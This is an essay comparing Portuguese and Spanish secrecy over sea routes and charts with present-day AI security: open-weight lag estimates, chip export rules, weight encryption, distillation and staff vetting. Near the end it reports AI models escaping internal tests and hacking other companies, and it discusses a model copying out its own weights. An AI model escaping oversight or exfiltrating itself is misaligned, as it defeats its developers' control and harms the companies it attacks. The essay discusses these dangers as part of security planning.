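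Banha de Andrade nevertheless wrote that the secrecy thesis was fundamentally true. Alves quotes him, then defends a much weaker version, that all writing leaves some things unsaid. This is hard to deny, but it falls short of Cortesão's claim that officials deliberately removed particular facts. The case for a deliberate policy is stronger for John II's reign than for Henry's time. According to the Biblioteca Nacional de Portugal, scholars unanimously accepted that there was official secrecy under John but disagreed about Henry. Porro Gutiérrez goes further in *Una antinomia protorrenacentista* (2003), describing a fifteenth-century policy of secrecy that involved manipulating chronicles, data and nautical charts.

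Vila-Santa reached the firmest negative conclusion in 2024. He accepts that the crown passed secrecy laws, ran a capable network of spies and planned some of its efforts well. But he finds no coherent policy behind them, and he holds that they failed in most cases. (These are separate claims, since an improvised policy might still delay rivals and a careful one might not.)

His best evidence is the Portuguese navigators the crown lost. Ferdinand Magellan went to Spain, João Afonso went to France, and António Eanes Pinteado went to England, where he helped launch its voyages to West Africa in the 1550s. Portuguese agents approached Magellan and Afonso three times each but brought neither home. All three men had quarrelled with their king, and Vila-Santa thinks the crown could easily have settled these disputes early on. By the time it made an offer, the men had better terms abroad and some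 reason to fear for their lives if they returned. The crown's fierce reputation may have frightened other pilots into staying, but it also discouraged those who had left from coming back.

### Partial successes

Vila-Santa makes an exception for rutters, which nobody before Linschoten seems to have collected on the same scale. He credits the captains' orders to destroy them rather than let an enemy take them. Since seamen generally preferred rutters to charts, this would have been an important but partial success. Jean Nicot, the French ambassador in Lisbon from 1559 to 1561, took home a manuscript of André Pires's book on seamanship, and Gesio collected several rutters for Spain about ten years later. The surviving documents may also exaggerate how much better rutters were protected than charts. Collectors kept handsome charts, but a copied rutter looked like a clerk's notes, and a captain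 might use it until it fell apart.

The evidence of organised secrecy is better for Spain under Philip II (reigned 1556–1598). Portuondo (2009), in *Secret Science*, describes how royal cosmographers compiled knowledge of the New World and had to guard it from foreign and internal enemies. Martin, in *Review of Secret Science*, sets out the rules. From September 1556 nobody could print or sell a book about the Indies until the Council of the Indies had examined it, and local officials could seize copies. Royal cosmographers could not publish their work on the New World, and the crown controlled access to their sources. A legal code of 1571 made these policies law. Philip III, his son and successor, made the information public.

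This secrecy also meant that the Spanish published little of their scientific work, which led later scholars to conclude that they cared more for the humanities than for science. Portuondo argues that these scholars were wrong. She bases her case on censorship orders, the papers of the Casa and the Council, and the cosmographers' unpublished work, rather than on the lack of publications itself. Cortesão had no comparable evidence for the hidden voyages he proposed.

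It is less clear how well Philip's restrictions worked against foreigners. Vila-Santa thinks the policy was failing by the 1580s, when the English were taking charts and rutters from captured ships. Censoring books could not prevent that, but for some decades it largely kept the cosmographers' full descriptions of the Indies out of the bookshops. This also hurt Spain, because scholars outside the royal offices could not correct the work or build on it.

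Spain's and Portugal's rivals also tried to keep their knowledge secret. Elizabeth I suppressed accounts of Drake's voyage round the world. When John Davis, who wrote *The Seaman's Secrets*, piloted a Dutch expedition to Asia, Richard Hakluyt negotiated his return to English service to stop more English knowledge from reaching the Dutch. By 1613 the Portuguese wanted Dutch knowledge, and their cosmographer João Baptista Lavanha sent a spy to find out how Dutch ships sailed from Madagascar to Java. Experienced governments evidently thought secrecy was worth some trouble, though they may have been wrong.

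### False pilots and false charts

A crown could also give its rivals wrong information. John III of Portugal sent a spy named Lagarto to pose as a navigation expert at the French court, where he discussed Francis I's plans for Canada and misled the king about geography. According to Vila-Santa, John was exploiting the high reputation of Portuguese pilots. In the 1530s, John's ambassador Pedro de Mascarenhas had warned him from Antwerp that impostors were using that reputation to find work abroad.

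Spain suspected Portugal of falsifying its charts as well. Moreno Madrid quotes the instruction of about 1575 to the Spanish ambassador in Lisbon, which stated that new Portuguese charts artificially shortened Portugal's voyages to its Indies and lengthened Spain's. Shortening the eastward voyage would have moved the Moluccas farther inside Portugal's half of the world. The islands lie only about six degrees inside that half, so overstating their eastward distance from the Tordesillas line by 4 per cent would have put them in Spain's. Honest errors in longitude were often much larger, so an official comparing two charts could not have told deliberate falsification from a bad estimate. The instruction is evidence only of what Spain suspected.

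The most famous chart work suspected of being deliberately misleading is the Atlas Miller, a lavish set of charts. Lopo Homem, Pedro Reinel and his son Jorge drew it for King Manuel from 1519, and António de Holanda painted it. Its world map joins South America to an imaginary southern land that extends to the far side of Asia, which would leave no way to reach the Moluccas by sailing west. Marques (2021), in *The Atlas Miller (1519–1522)*, calls it a deliberate deception, meant to turn Charles V of Spain against Magellan's project. He argues that Manuel intended it for his new queen, Charles's sister Leonor, and that she took it with her when she left Portugal in 1523.

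Luís Filipe Thomaz, who wrote for the same facsimile edition as Marques, is more cautious. In *Atlas Miller*, a page by the edition's publisher, Moleiro, he suggests that the atlas was a state gift and propaganda for Manuel's empire, and he treats the Magellan connection as a hypothesis. Marques rules out a gift to a foreign ruler because two pages are unfinished, but Manuel's death in 1521 could explain that. Thomaz also points out that the atlas shows the Moluccas fairly accurately, which is strange if the chartmakers wanted to confuse people looking for the islands.

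Thomaz offers one good reason to think that the chartmakers distorted the map on purpose. Other charts of the period attributed to the Reinels leave unexplored coasts blank, while the Atlas Miller fills them with invented land. Still, the chartmakers may have added this land to flatter one king rather than to deceive another.

Marques says his ideas are now universally accepted, and calls a change in the French national library's catalogue the decisive moment. But the change he describes added the painter's name, which has no bearing on whether the atlas was a deception. The dates are a bigger problem for his theory. Magellan sailed in 1519, and the only one of his ships to complete the circumnavigation reached Spain in September 1522. If Leonor brought the atlas to her brother in 1523, he already knew by then that the voyage was possible.

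### What leaves a record

Even a complete list of the known leaks would not show how often secrecy worked. Suppose foreigners tried to obtain 100 documents and got 40. If records survive for half of the successes but only a tenth of the failures, historians would know of 20 successes and 6 failures, and would put the foreigners' success rate at 77 per cent instead of 40. The figures are invented, but the imbalance is plausible. An agent who bought a chart wrote to his employer or sent in a bill, but a chartmaker who turned a foreigner away had no reason to write anything down.

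Failed spying did sometimes leave records. In November 1510 the Spanish imprisoned Alonso Álvarez, whom King Manuel had sent to Seville to learn about Spanish discoveries and win over the pilot Juan Rodríguez Mafra. Historians can follow the case because it caused a diplomatic quarrel and the crown later had the Casa's constable paid 10,000 maravedís for the time Álvarez was held there.

The known cases may overstate the true rate of leakage, but they may also understate it, since a skilful thief left no evidence. Moreno Madrid found no sign in his sources that anyone stole or copied charts aboard Spanish and Portuguese ships between 1500 and 1580, but he doubts that thousands of voyages passed without a single case. He also notes that spies without diplomatic cover left much less evidence than ambassadors did.

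Counting leaks also doesn't show how long each one took. The Cantino chart and the *Esmeraldo de Situ Orbis* each count as one leak, but the chart left Lisbon within weeks of the latest discoveries drawn on it, while the *Esmeraldo* took more than sixty years to reach Spain in Gesio's collection.

Some claims do not depend on how complete the record is. Surviving laws and papers from arrests and lawsuits show that the two crowns tried to restrict knowledge. One well-documented leak is enough to prove that they did not keep all of it secret. The careers of Magellan, Afonso and Pinteado prove that Portugal could not always keep its most valuable experts.

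Claims about how often secrecy failed are much less secure. Vila-Santa may be right that it failed in most cases, but nobody knows how many cases there were. A list of leaks also cannot establish his broader claim that knowledge is uncontrollable by nature, because a crown that lost a secret after thirty years had controlled it until then. Moreno Madrid, who is critical of the secrecy thesis, suspects that information under looser control spread even farther than charts did. If so, the rules had some effect, but measuring that effect would require comparing how fast guarded and unguarded knowledge of the same kind reached foreigners.

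## How long it took rivals to catch up

The sea route to India leaked in about three years, but Portugal had no steady European competitor on it for almost a century. Vasco da Gama's fleet came home in the summer of 1499, the first ship in July and Gama a month or two later. Cantino had his chart by November 1502. The first Dutch fleet for Asia sailed in April 1595, 96 years after Gama's return.

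The table measures catch-up time from the year Portugal first had the knowledge to the year the rival's ships set out.

| Knowledge | Portugal had it | Earliest dated leak | Rival's ships sailed | Time to leak | Time to capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cape route to Asia | 1499 | Cantino's chart, 1502 | France, 1529 | 3 years | 30 years |
| Cape route to Asia | 1499 | Cantino's chart, 1502 | Dutch Republic, 1595 | 3 years | 96 years |
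| Position of the Moluccas | 1512 | Magellan's move to Spain, 1517 | Spain, 1519 | 5 years | 7 years |
| Gold Coast trade | 1471 | Castilian fleet, 1478 | Castile, 1478 | 7 years | 7 years |
| Gold Coast trade | 1471 | Castilian fleet, 1478 | England, 1553 | 7 years | 82 years |

The times to leak are upper limits, since an earlier leak may have left no record. The times to capability depend on which voyage one counts. Jean Parmentier, a captain from Dieppe, took two ships round the Cape and reached Sumatra in 1529, but he and his brother died there of fever, and no regular French trade followed. The Englishman James Lancaster sailed round the Cape as far as the Malay Peninsula in the early 1590s. Neither voyage took much business from Portugal, so the Dutch date matters more for a crown that depended on the spice trade.

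Castile caught up with Portugal on the Gold Coast almost at once but then had to leave. Castilian ships went there during a war with Portugal in the 1470s, but a Portuguese squadron captured much of the fleet of 1478, and Castile gave up the Guinea trade in the peace treaty of 1479. The English came much later. Vila-Santa dates their first West African voyages to 1551–59, but the earliest of these went only to Morocco. The first English expedition to reach the Gold Coast left in August 1553 with the Portuguese pilot Pinteado aboard. Only about forty of its 140 men came home, though they brought gold.

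### Houtman's voyage to Java

According to Who Was Who in Indology's *HOUTMAN, Cornelis de*, Cornelis de Houtman, a brewer's son from Gouda, and his brother Frederick spent 1592 and 1593 in Lisbon as merchants, spying on the Asian trade for a group of Amsterdam investors. The Portuguese caught them but released them for a ransom. The investors, who called their firm the Compagnie van Verre (Company of Distant Lands), then put Cornelis in command of four ships and about 250 men.

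Houtman's fleet left the island of Texel on 2 April 1595 and reached Engano, off Sumatra, on 6 June 1596, according to the Huygens Institute's database *The Dutch East India Company's shipping between the Netherlands and Asia 1595-1795*. The voyage took fourteen months, even with Linschoten's directions. Gama had sailed from Lisbon to India in ten and a half months without any directions for most of the way. Houtman was going farther, and he lost several months at Madagascar because scurvy had left his crews too weak to go on. Leen Helmink Antique Maps, a dealer, also lists inadequate charts and quarrels among the crew as problems on the voyage. The leaked directions got the ships to Asia, but their officers still lacked experience.

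Later that June the fleet reached Bantam, a pepper port in western Java. Houtman fell out with the town's rulers, who imprisoned him until his men paid for his release. So many sailors died that the survivors could no longer man four ships, and they burned the *Amsterdam*. The other three came home in August 1597 with fewer than a hundred of the original crew and no profit. Houtman sailed again in 1598, and the next year Acehnese serving Portuguese interests killed him off Sumatra.

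The voyage failed as a business venture, but it showed other investors that Dutch ships could reach the pepper ports and return. By the time the Dutch East India Company took over the trade in 1602, Dutch merchants had sent out 65 ships in fifteen fleets. After sending none for a century, they surpassed Portugal's Asian traffic in seven years.

### What rivals lacked besides knowledge

For part of those 96 years, the Dutch Republic did not exist and so could not use Cantino's chart. In 1502 the Dutch provinces belonged to the Habsburgs, and they broke with Philip II only in the second half of the century.

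The voyages also needed investors who could wait for a return. Houtman's investors waited 28 months for their ships and then got nothing. Amsterdam had more people able to take such a risk after 1585, when Philip's troops recaptured Antwerp and many of its merchants moved north. Until then, Dutch traders had less reason to try, because they could buy Asian spices in Lisbon and make a decent living reselling them in northern Europe.

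Philip's closure of the Iberian ports in 1594 took that living away. It is the usual explanation for why the Dutch sailed when they did, but it can't be the whole explanation. The Houtman brothers' trip to Lisbon in 1592 shows that some Amsterdam merchants were already looking into the route. More likely, the closure made a speculative project urgent and made it easier to find backers for the fleets that followed.

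France and England had ships and ports, but each lacked political will or stability. Vila-Santa concludes that civil war left France without the means to mount a full challenge to Portugal and Spain. Portuguese diplomats also tried to weaken their rivals' political will directly. João Pereira Dantas, an ambassador active in France and England between 1557 and 1568, tried to stop expeditions from leaving port and keep Portuguese experts out of foreign service. Vila-Santa sees these efforts as parts of a single policy and judges that most of Dantas's bribes and schemes achieved nothing.

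Portugal could also use force against anyone who did arrive, as it did against the Castilians in 1478. Even a merchant who knew the route to Asia had to pay for guns and expect to lose some ships.

This suggests that the lack of ships, money and allies held rivals back more than the lack of a chart did, though secrecy may also have delayed them. The Cantino chart showed roughly where India lay, but a merchant planning a voyage also wanted rutters, and the Dutch had no large set of these until Linschoten came home in 1592. Parmentier's voyage shows that a bold captain could do without them, but a cautious investor might not have paid for a second attempt.

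Vila-Santa cites the biographer Charles McKew Parr's view that the *Itinerario* emboldened Dutch and English merchants who had hesitated to use unfamiliar routes, partly because it exaggerated how weak the Portuguese had become. If Parr is right, the book gave merchants some of their confidence as well as directions, so it is hard to separate lack of knowledge from lack of will as explanations for the rivals' delay.

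### A simple model of the delay

A toy model helps to show when secrecy buys time. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. A rival can act once it has both the knowledge and the complements, so

rival's date = the later of (date it gets the knowledge + time to absorb it) and (date it has the complements).

A rival learns a secret when it leaks or when the rival works it out independently, whichever comes first.

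Suppose a secret leaks in year 10, and a rival needs five years to learn to use it but can't raise the ships and money until year 60. The rival sails in year 60. Keeping the secret until year 40 would not have delayed it, because it would still have been waiting for ships and money. But if the ships and money had been ready in year 12, the rival would have sailed in year 15, and every extra year of secrecy would have delayed it by a year.

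When Magellan arrived in October 1517, Spain already had most of what it needed to use his knowledge, including ships, financiers and a legal argument for going west to the Moluccas. He sailed less than two years later, in September 1519. The duke of Ferrara, who had a chart but no fleet, is an extreme example of a recipient without the means to use a leak.

The model's main fault is treating the two dates as unrelated. A leak can help a rival acquire the complements sooner, as the *Itinerario* may have done by encouraging investors. Rivals also acquire knowledge in pieces, and may have enough for one dangerous voyage decades before they have enough to sustain a trade.

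### How the number of holders affects a secret

The leak date depends partly on how many people know the secret. If each of *n* people leaks it with a yearly probability *p*, independently of the others, then

chance that the secret survives *t* years = (1 − p)^(n × t).

If each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a secret in any given year (*p* = 1 per cent), a secret shared by five people has a 78 per cent chance of lasting five years. With fifty people, the chance falls to 8 per cent. Half of all secrets shared by five people would leak within about fourteen years, compared with about seventeen months for those shared by fifty.

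Lisbon could not have kept the number of people who knew the route anywhere near five. Every ship to India needed at least one pilot who knew the way, the fleets sailed every year, and chartmakers and officials in Lisbon also knew much of the route. The formula also shows that cutting the number of people who know a secret to a tenth protects it about as well as making each of them ten times more reliable.

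The assumption that holders leak independently is doubtful, because they tend to leak for shared reasons. A king who pays his pilots badly gives all of them a motive. One ambassador with money may recruit several people, and an emigrant who does well abroad can send for his friends. An arrest may frighten everyone who remains.

Shared causes make leaks come in clusters, so a leak-free period is more likely than the formula predicts for the same average risk. Suppose that in half of all kingdoms the pilots are content and never leak, while in the other half each pilot has a 2 per cent chance of leaking each year. The average is still 1 per cent. But fifty pilots keep the secret for five years about 50 per cent of the time, instead of the 8 per cent the formula gives, because kingdoms with contented pilots always succeed and the others nearly always fail. A holder therefore can't tell much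 from a clean record about how it would fare after a pay cut or a quarrel.

Rivals can also discover a secret without any leak. If the probability that one does so in a given year is *r*, the chance that the secret survives *t* years is multiplied by (1 − r)^t. With *r* at 20 per cent, the secret held by the five people has only a 25 per cent chance of lasting five years, and that would rise to just 33 per cent if none of them ever leaked it.

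Independent discovery at sea was slow and expensive because testing each idea meant risking a ship, but it did happen. In 1611 the Dutch captain Hendrik Brouwer sailed east from the Cape on the strong westerlies far to the south, then turned north for Java, and cut months off the usual passage. The Portuguese did not have this knowledge, and within two years they were trying to steal it.

### How far others trail the AI frontier

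There is no dated list of AI model leaks to compare with the Iberian one. The closest substitute is how long other developers take to match a frontier model's test scores. Most studies compare the best closed models with open-weight ones, which outsiders can run and test themselves.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. To test this, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. It also tried a stricter rule, which required the open model to have the higher best estimate. Epoch's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its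 findings, gives a separate figure for hacking and other cyber skills. Epoch has also compared American with Chinese models since 2023.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested a single Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used a method from school examinations, in which

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)),

and estimated every task's difficulty and every model's ability together. It then placed DeepSeek's model on the American trend line.

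Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a simpler method, counting the days between each major open-weight release and the first public closed model that scored at least as high on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on seventeen tests, eight of them private. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported an estimate for cyber capabilities from the UK's AI Security Institute.

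| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | The same, cyber skills only | 6–7 months |
| Semafor, August 2026 | The same, cyber skills only | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
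| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | 64 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, at release | 175 days |

The choice of test explains much of the spread. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro did very well on mathematics competitions, scoring 97 per cent on one where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Epoch suspects that open-weight developers tune their models harder to public tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. CAISI is an American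 agency grading a Chinese competitor, so it has an interest in the result, but it chose its tests before seeing the scores.

The lag also depends on the day it is measured. It is smallest when an open-weight model comes out, then grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. An average over several months will always be larger than the release-day figure.

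A small gap in scores can take months to close, so Stanford University's 2026 AI Index does not necessarily contradict these estimates. Business Today (2026) quotes its finding that the performance gap between the US and China has "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. In Epoch AI's data, open-weight models were on average 8 points behind on an index where the leaders scored nearly 160, a gap of about 5 per cent. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

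Open-weight models therefore seem to trail by two to ten months, and by more than half a year on many tests their developers could not prepare for. Raschka's newest figures point to the lower end, but they come from one index, and government cyber tests give reason for caution. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release by Raschka's count, but UK AISI and CAISI found it significantly below the newest frontier models in those tests (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

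### What the gap includes

These figures measure how long a company took to match a rival's capability. They don't distinguish between stealing weights, hiring a researcher, distilling a competitor's answers, reading published papers and having the idea independently. Most companies probably do several of these at once, and their own legitimate work always contributes. Neither a short gap nor a long one proves whether secrets leaked.

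DeepSeek's R1 shows how hard it is to tell which channel a rival used to catch up. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024 and kept its training method secret. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, and described how it had trained the model. OpenAI's release had already shown every other developer that such a model was possible. DeepSeek may have needed only that knowledge, or it may also have learned from OpenAI's answers, as OpenAI suspects.

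The starting date is also uncertain. Researchers count from a model's public release, but by then its developer has usually had it for some time and may have better models that it doesn't sell. Raschka and Epoch both acknowledge that the true lead may therefore be longer. The same mistake in the Iberian table would be to date Portugal's knowledge from the day a foreigner first saw a Portuguese ship unloading pepper.

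### Chips as a complement

Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and the US government has tried since 2022 to keep the best ones from Chinese companies. Some of those companies instead rented computing power from data centres in other countries. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop this (BIS, 2026).

The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), explains the rule. Since 19 November, anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it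 handles. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2022, rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, while companies train frontier models on tens of thousands. Linked data centres count together towards the threshold, and those already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The same rule formally removed the export category for AI model weights, which the previous administration had created in January 2025. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the government had already said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the regulation containing that category. US export law now concentrates on the complement to model weights and no longer has a special category for the weights themselves.

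Early reports suggest that chip access does affect the pace. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) quotes unnamed people who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI, another Chinese company, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One source blamed this partly on American developers' better defences against distillation, and said the chip rule could delay the launch until 2027. These predictions come from people who may want the rule changed, and nobody could have measured its results a week after it took effect.

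Doubling the time between releases would increase the average lag, but by less than double. Suppose that every new Moonshot model arrives two months behind the frontier and then falls further behind until the next one. With releases six months apart, the lag grows from two months to eight and averages five. With releases a year apart, it grows from two months to fourteen and averages eight. The real effect could be larger, because a shortage of chips might also make each new model arrive further behind.

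Chips alone are not enough, either. Amazon can buy as many as it can afford, yet its best open-weight model trailed Moonshot's by about three months on Raschka's measure. Amazon may not have been trying as hard to lead in open-weight models, or Moonshot may have better methods.

### How quickly the knowledge aged

Dutch captains used the *Itinerario* for about fifteen years, until their own discoveries superseded it. Its instructions would still have taken a ship to Java, because the winds had not changed.

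A stolen model goes out of date much faster. Claude Fable 5.1 reached its score on Raschka's index at the start of September 2026. If someone had stolen its weights that day, anyone could have downloaded a model with about the same score for free 64 days later. On harder private tests, the thief's advantage might have lasted most of a year. Either way, a thief would have to keep stealing newer models to stay near the frontier.

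The equipment needed to run a model of a given ability also gets cheaper. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. A company without access to large data centres may be unable to train a frontier model, but it can often run a comparable one a year later on equipment from a shop. By contrast, an ocean-going ship cost a merchant about as much in 1595 as it had in 1585.

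An old model can still do damage because it keeps its abilities when a better one appears. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model about half a year behind in cyber skills, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

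## What the history can and cannot justify in AI security policy

Portugal and Spain together make one historical case, and writers on secrecy choose it partly because it leaked. Other secrets did not leak. So few people knew the recipe for Greek fire, a liquid Byzantine crews used to burn enemy ships, that historians still argue about its ingredients. A general rule about how long states can keep technical secrets would need many such cases, including ones where the secret was kept. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of open research questions, recommends a review of this kind and suggests starting with the Manhattan Project. But researchers who compare AI with the atomic bomb disagree about the role of secrecy, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

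One case can still disprove a sweeping claim. Portugal lost the secret of its route to India within about three years but kept most of Europe's sea trade with Asia for almost a century, so a leak does not always end the holder's advantage. A case can also alert planners to risks they might overlook, such as a trusted clerk with no plan to betray anyone. But one case can't be used to calculate the chance that a particular company will lose its weights, or how many months a particular defence will gain.

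### How weights differ from charts

Sixteenth-century ambassadors wrote home in cipher, but a pilot had to read his chart at a glance, so enciphering it would have made it useless. A developer can keep weights encrypted almost all the time. In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, the weights would reach the chip encrypted, and only the chip could decrypt them. The chip would encrypt its data again before the rest of the computer could read it. Someone who copied the file would also need the key, which is usually about 32 bytes long and would fit on a slip of paper.

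Today's chips don't fully protect the model weights they process. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor to keep other software out of their memory, and manufacturers don't promise security against physical attacks. Even so, encryption and central storage favour the defender, and Lisbon's failure to protect its charts is weak evidence that a developer would fail to protect weights. It is better evidence that a developer would fail to protect algorithmic insights, which cannot stay encrypted while researchers work with them.

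Other differences favour the thief. A stolen model needs no pilot and works as soon as someone loads it onto suitable chips, so the long delay that benefited Portugal could nearly disappear. Large organisations might still be slow to use it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes fields where the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in practice. But a criminal who wants to break into computers doesn't need a regulator's approval and can put up with a model that often fails.

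AI systems can also act on networks themselves. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #78* that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped from internal tests and hacked other companies. A developer therefore has to consider that a model might copy out its own weights, a danger no chartmaker faced. Thiergart and colleagues class this as a form of insider threat. Many defences against foreign states would also help against it, but their first draft contains none designed specifically for this threat.

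### Guarding a monopoly and preventing misuse

Lisbon wanted to keep its main rivals out of a profitable trade, so it gained from every year they stayed away. A foreigner with a chart could do little harm until someone gave him ships. Preventing catastrophic misuse of AI is harder, because a single leak to someone who wants to cause a disaster may be enough.

Suppose that ten groups try to steal a secret, and the holder has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. On average nine will fail, and a trade monopoly could probably survive one competitor. But the chance that all ten fail is only

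0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent.

To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all of ten independent attempts to steal model weights, the holder would need about a 99 per cent chance of stopping each. Security good enough to preserve a monopoly can therefore be much too weak to prevent misuse.

Most thieves don't want a catastrophe, so who gets the weights matters a great deal. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose defending weights against well-funded terrorists and ideological insiders, and consider security against superpowers implausible. They think the public release of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival state, because nobody can withdraw the model once it is released and terrorists could use it.

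A state that stole model weights might fail to keep them to itself. Caverio copied Cantino's chart before it reached the Duke of Ferrara. Stolen weights would be only as secure as the thief's computers, so theft by a state could also lead to public release.

The owners of secret knowledge might misuse it, just as a thief might. For people on the coasts of Africa and India, the immediate danger came from the Portuguese, who already had the charts, so better security in Lisbon would not have helped them. Securing weights likewise does not stop a developer or its government from misusing them.

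### Deciding what the delay is for

If a secret will probably get out eventually, its holder should treat secrecy as a way to gain time and decide beforehand how to use that time. Portugal used some of it to build a military position. By 1515, sixteen years after Gama's return, its forces had taken Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, ports from which they could tax or attack other people's shipping. Parmentier's French ships did not reach Sumatra until 1529. Secrecy explains only part of that delay, and it's doubtful that anyone in Lisbon had planned all this in 1499, but when competitors came, the Portuguese had these ports as well as their charts to protect them.

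Secrecy has a clearer purpose in a current example. *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (ABC News, 2026) reports that unreleased models from the two companies separately found flaws in some of the mathematical problems used to encrypt information online. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) called undisclosed discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, urged organisations to switch to newer encryption as soon as possible. Each month the discoveries stay secret gives more organisations time to switch.

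The switch won't protect the encrypted messages that the NSA says adversaries are already storing to decrypt later. For those messages, delay helps only because some secrets stop mattering with age.

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that a lead would last long enough for the hardest task, making powerful AI safe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarises his argument that key ideas would leak even with security like that at Los Alamos, where American scientists designed the first atomic bombs. Rival teams would stay close behind, leaving very little time for safety research, so Ord rejects plans to postpone this research until just before powerful AI arrives.

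Open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly two to ten months, which makes his objection more serious. A developer could use eight months to help other companies repair software that its new model can attack, but it could not count on solving a research problem of unknown size in that time. For broader problems, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) proposes a repeated three-step process for making society more resilient. This process can begin before any particular model exists.

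A company that finds itself six months ahead could spend the time on safety or on getting twelve months ahead, and its investors are likely to prefer the second. Deciding in advance how to use a lead also guards against that temptation.

### How many people know, and whether they stay

The fewer people who hold a complete secret, the longer it is likely to last. Portugal could limit the number of chartmakers, such as Lopo Homem, who held its secrets, but it could not limit the number of pilots without sending fewer ships. The lesson applies better to model weights than it did to charts, because customers can use a model without having its weights.

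Competitors can take a model's abilities without taking its weights, though. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the NSA, the FBI and CISA, America's cyber-defence agency, warned in September 2026 that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models. A company could cut the number of employees with access to the weights from fifty to five and still lose much of a model's value through the service it offers customers.

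Limiting access to insights has greater drawbacks, because the strictest levels interfere with ordinary research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to decide which insights justify those levels. That seems right, since a company that applied them to every useful technique would soon have trouble training models.

Protecting a secret also requires keeping the people who know it. Magellan, Afonso and Pinteado had all quarrelled with their king before they left, but these three careers cannot show how much grievances mattered, or how much employers would gain by settling them early. Many of the men who stayed may have had grievances too, and nobody has counted their complaints. If 90 per cent of Portuguese experts had a grievance, three chosen at random would all have had one 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). If only 20 per cent did, this would happen less than 1 per cent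 of the time.

The lesson may be worth following anyway because it costs little. Giving staff fair credit, reasonable pay and a manager who answers complaints is cheaper than trying to win back someone who, like Magellan, already has better terms abroad.

Addressing employees' grievances won't stop every departure. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, argues that controls can become largely ineffective over time as experts move to the countries with the best rewards and computing facilities. Some leaks have nothing to do with grievances. Linschoten seems to have been happy with his employer. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a researcher who visits a hostile country and cannot leave until he tells officials about confidential research. A pay rise would not have prevented that.

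Stricter vetting might catch some of these risks. Thiergart and colleagues propose sorting staff into five levels, interviewing referees for those with the most sensitive access, and restricting what those staff can do after leaving. They are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough to counter a foreign state without government help. Vetting can also create the grievances that employers are trying to avoid. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies, and removing them all would send their skills abroad. Portugal's threats had a similar drawback, because they gave experts who had already left a reason not to return.

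### Controlling the complements

Portugal's rivals seem to have waited longer for ships, money and allies than for charts. This suggests protecting the scarce resources needed to use a secret, as well as the secret itself. For AI, those resources are mainly advanced chips, which few companies can make and inspectors can count.

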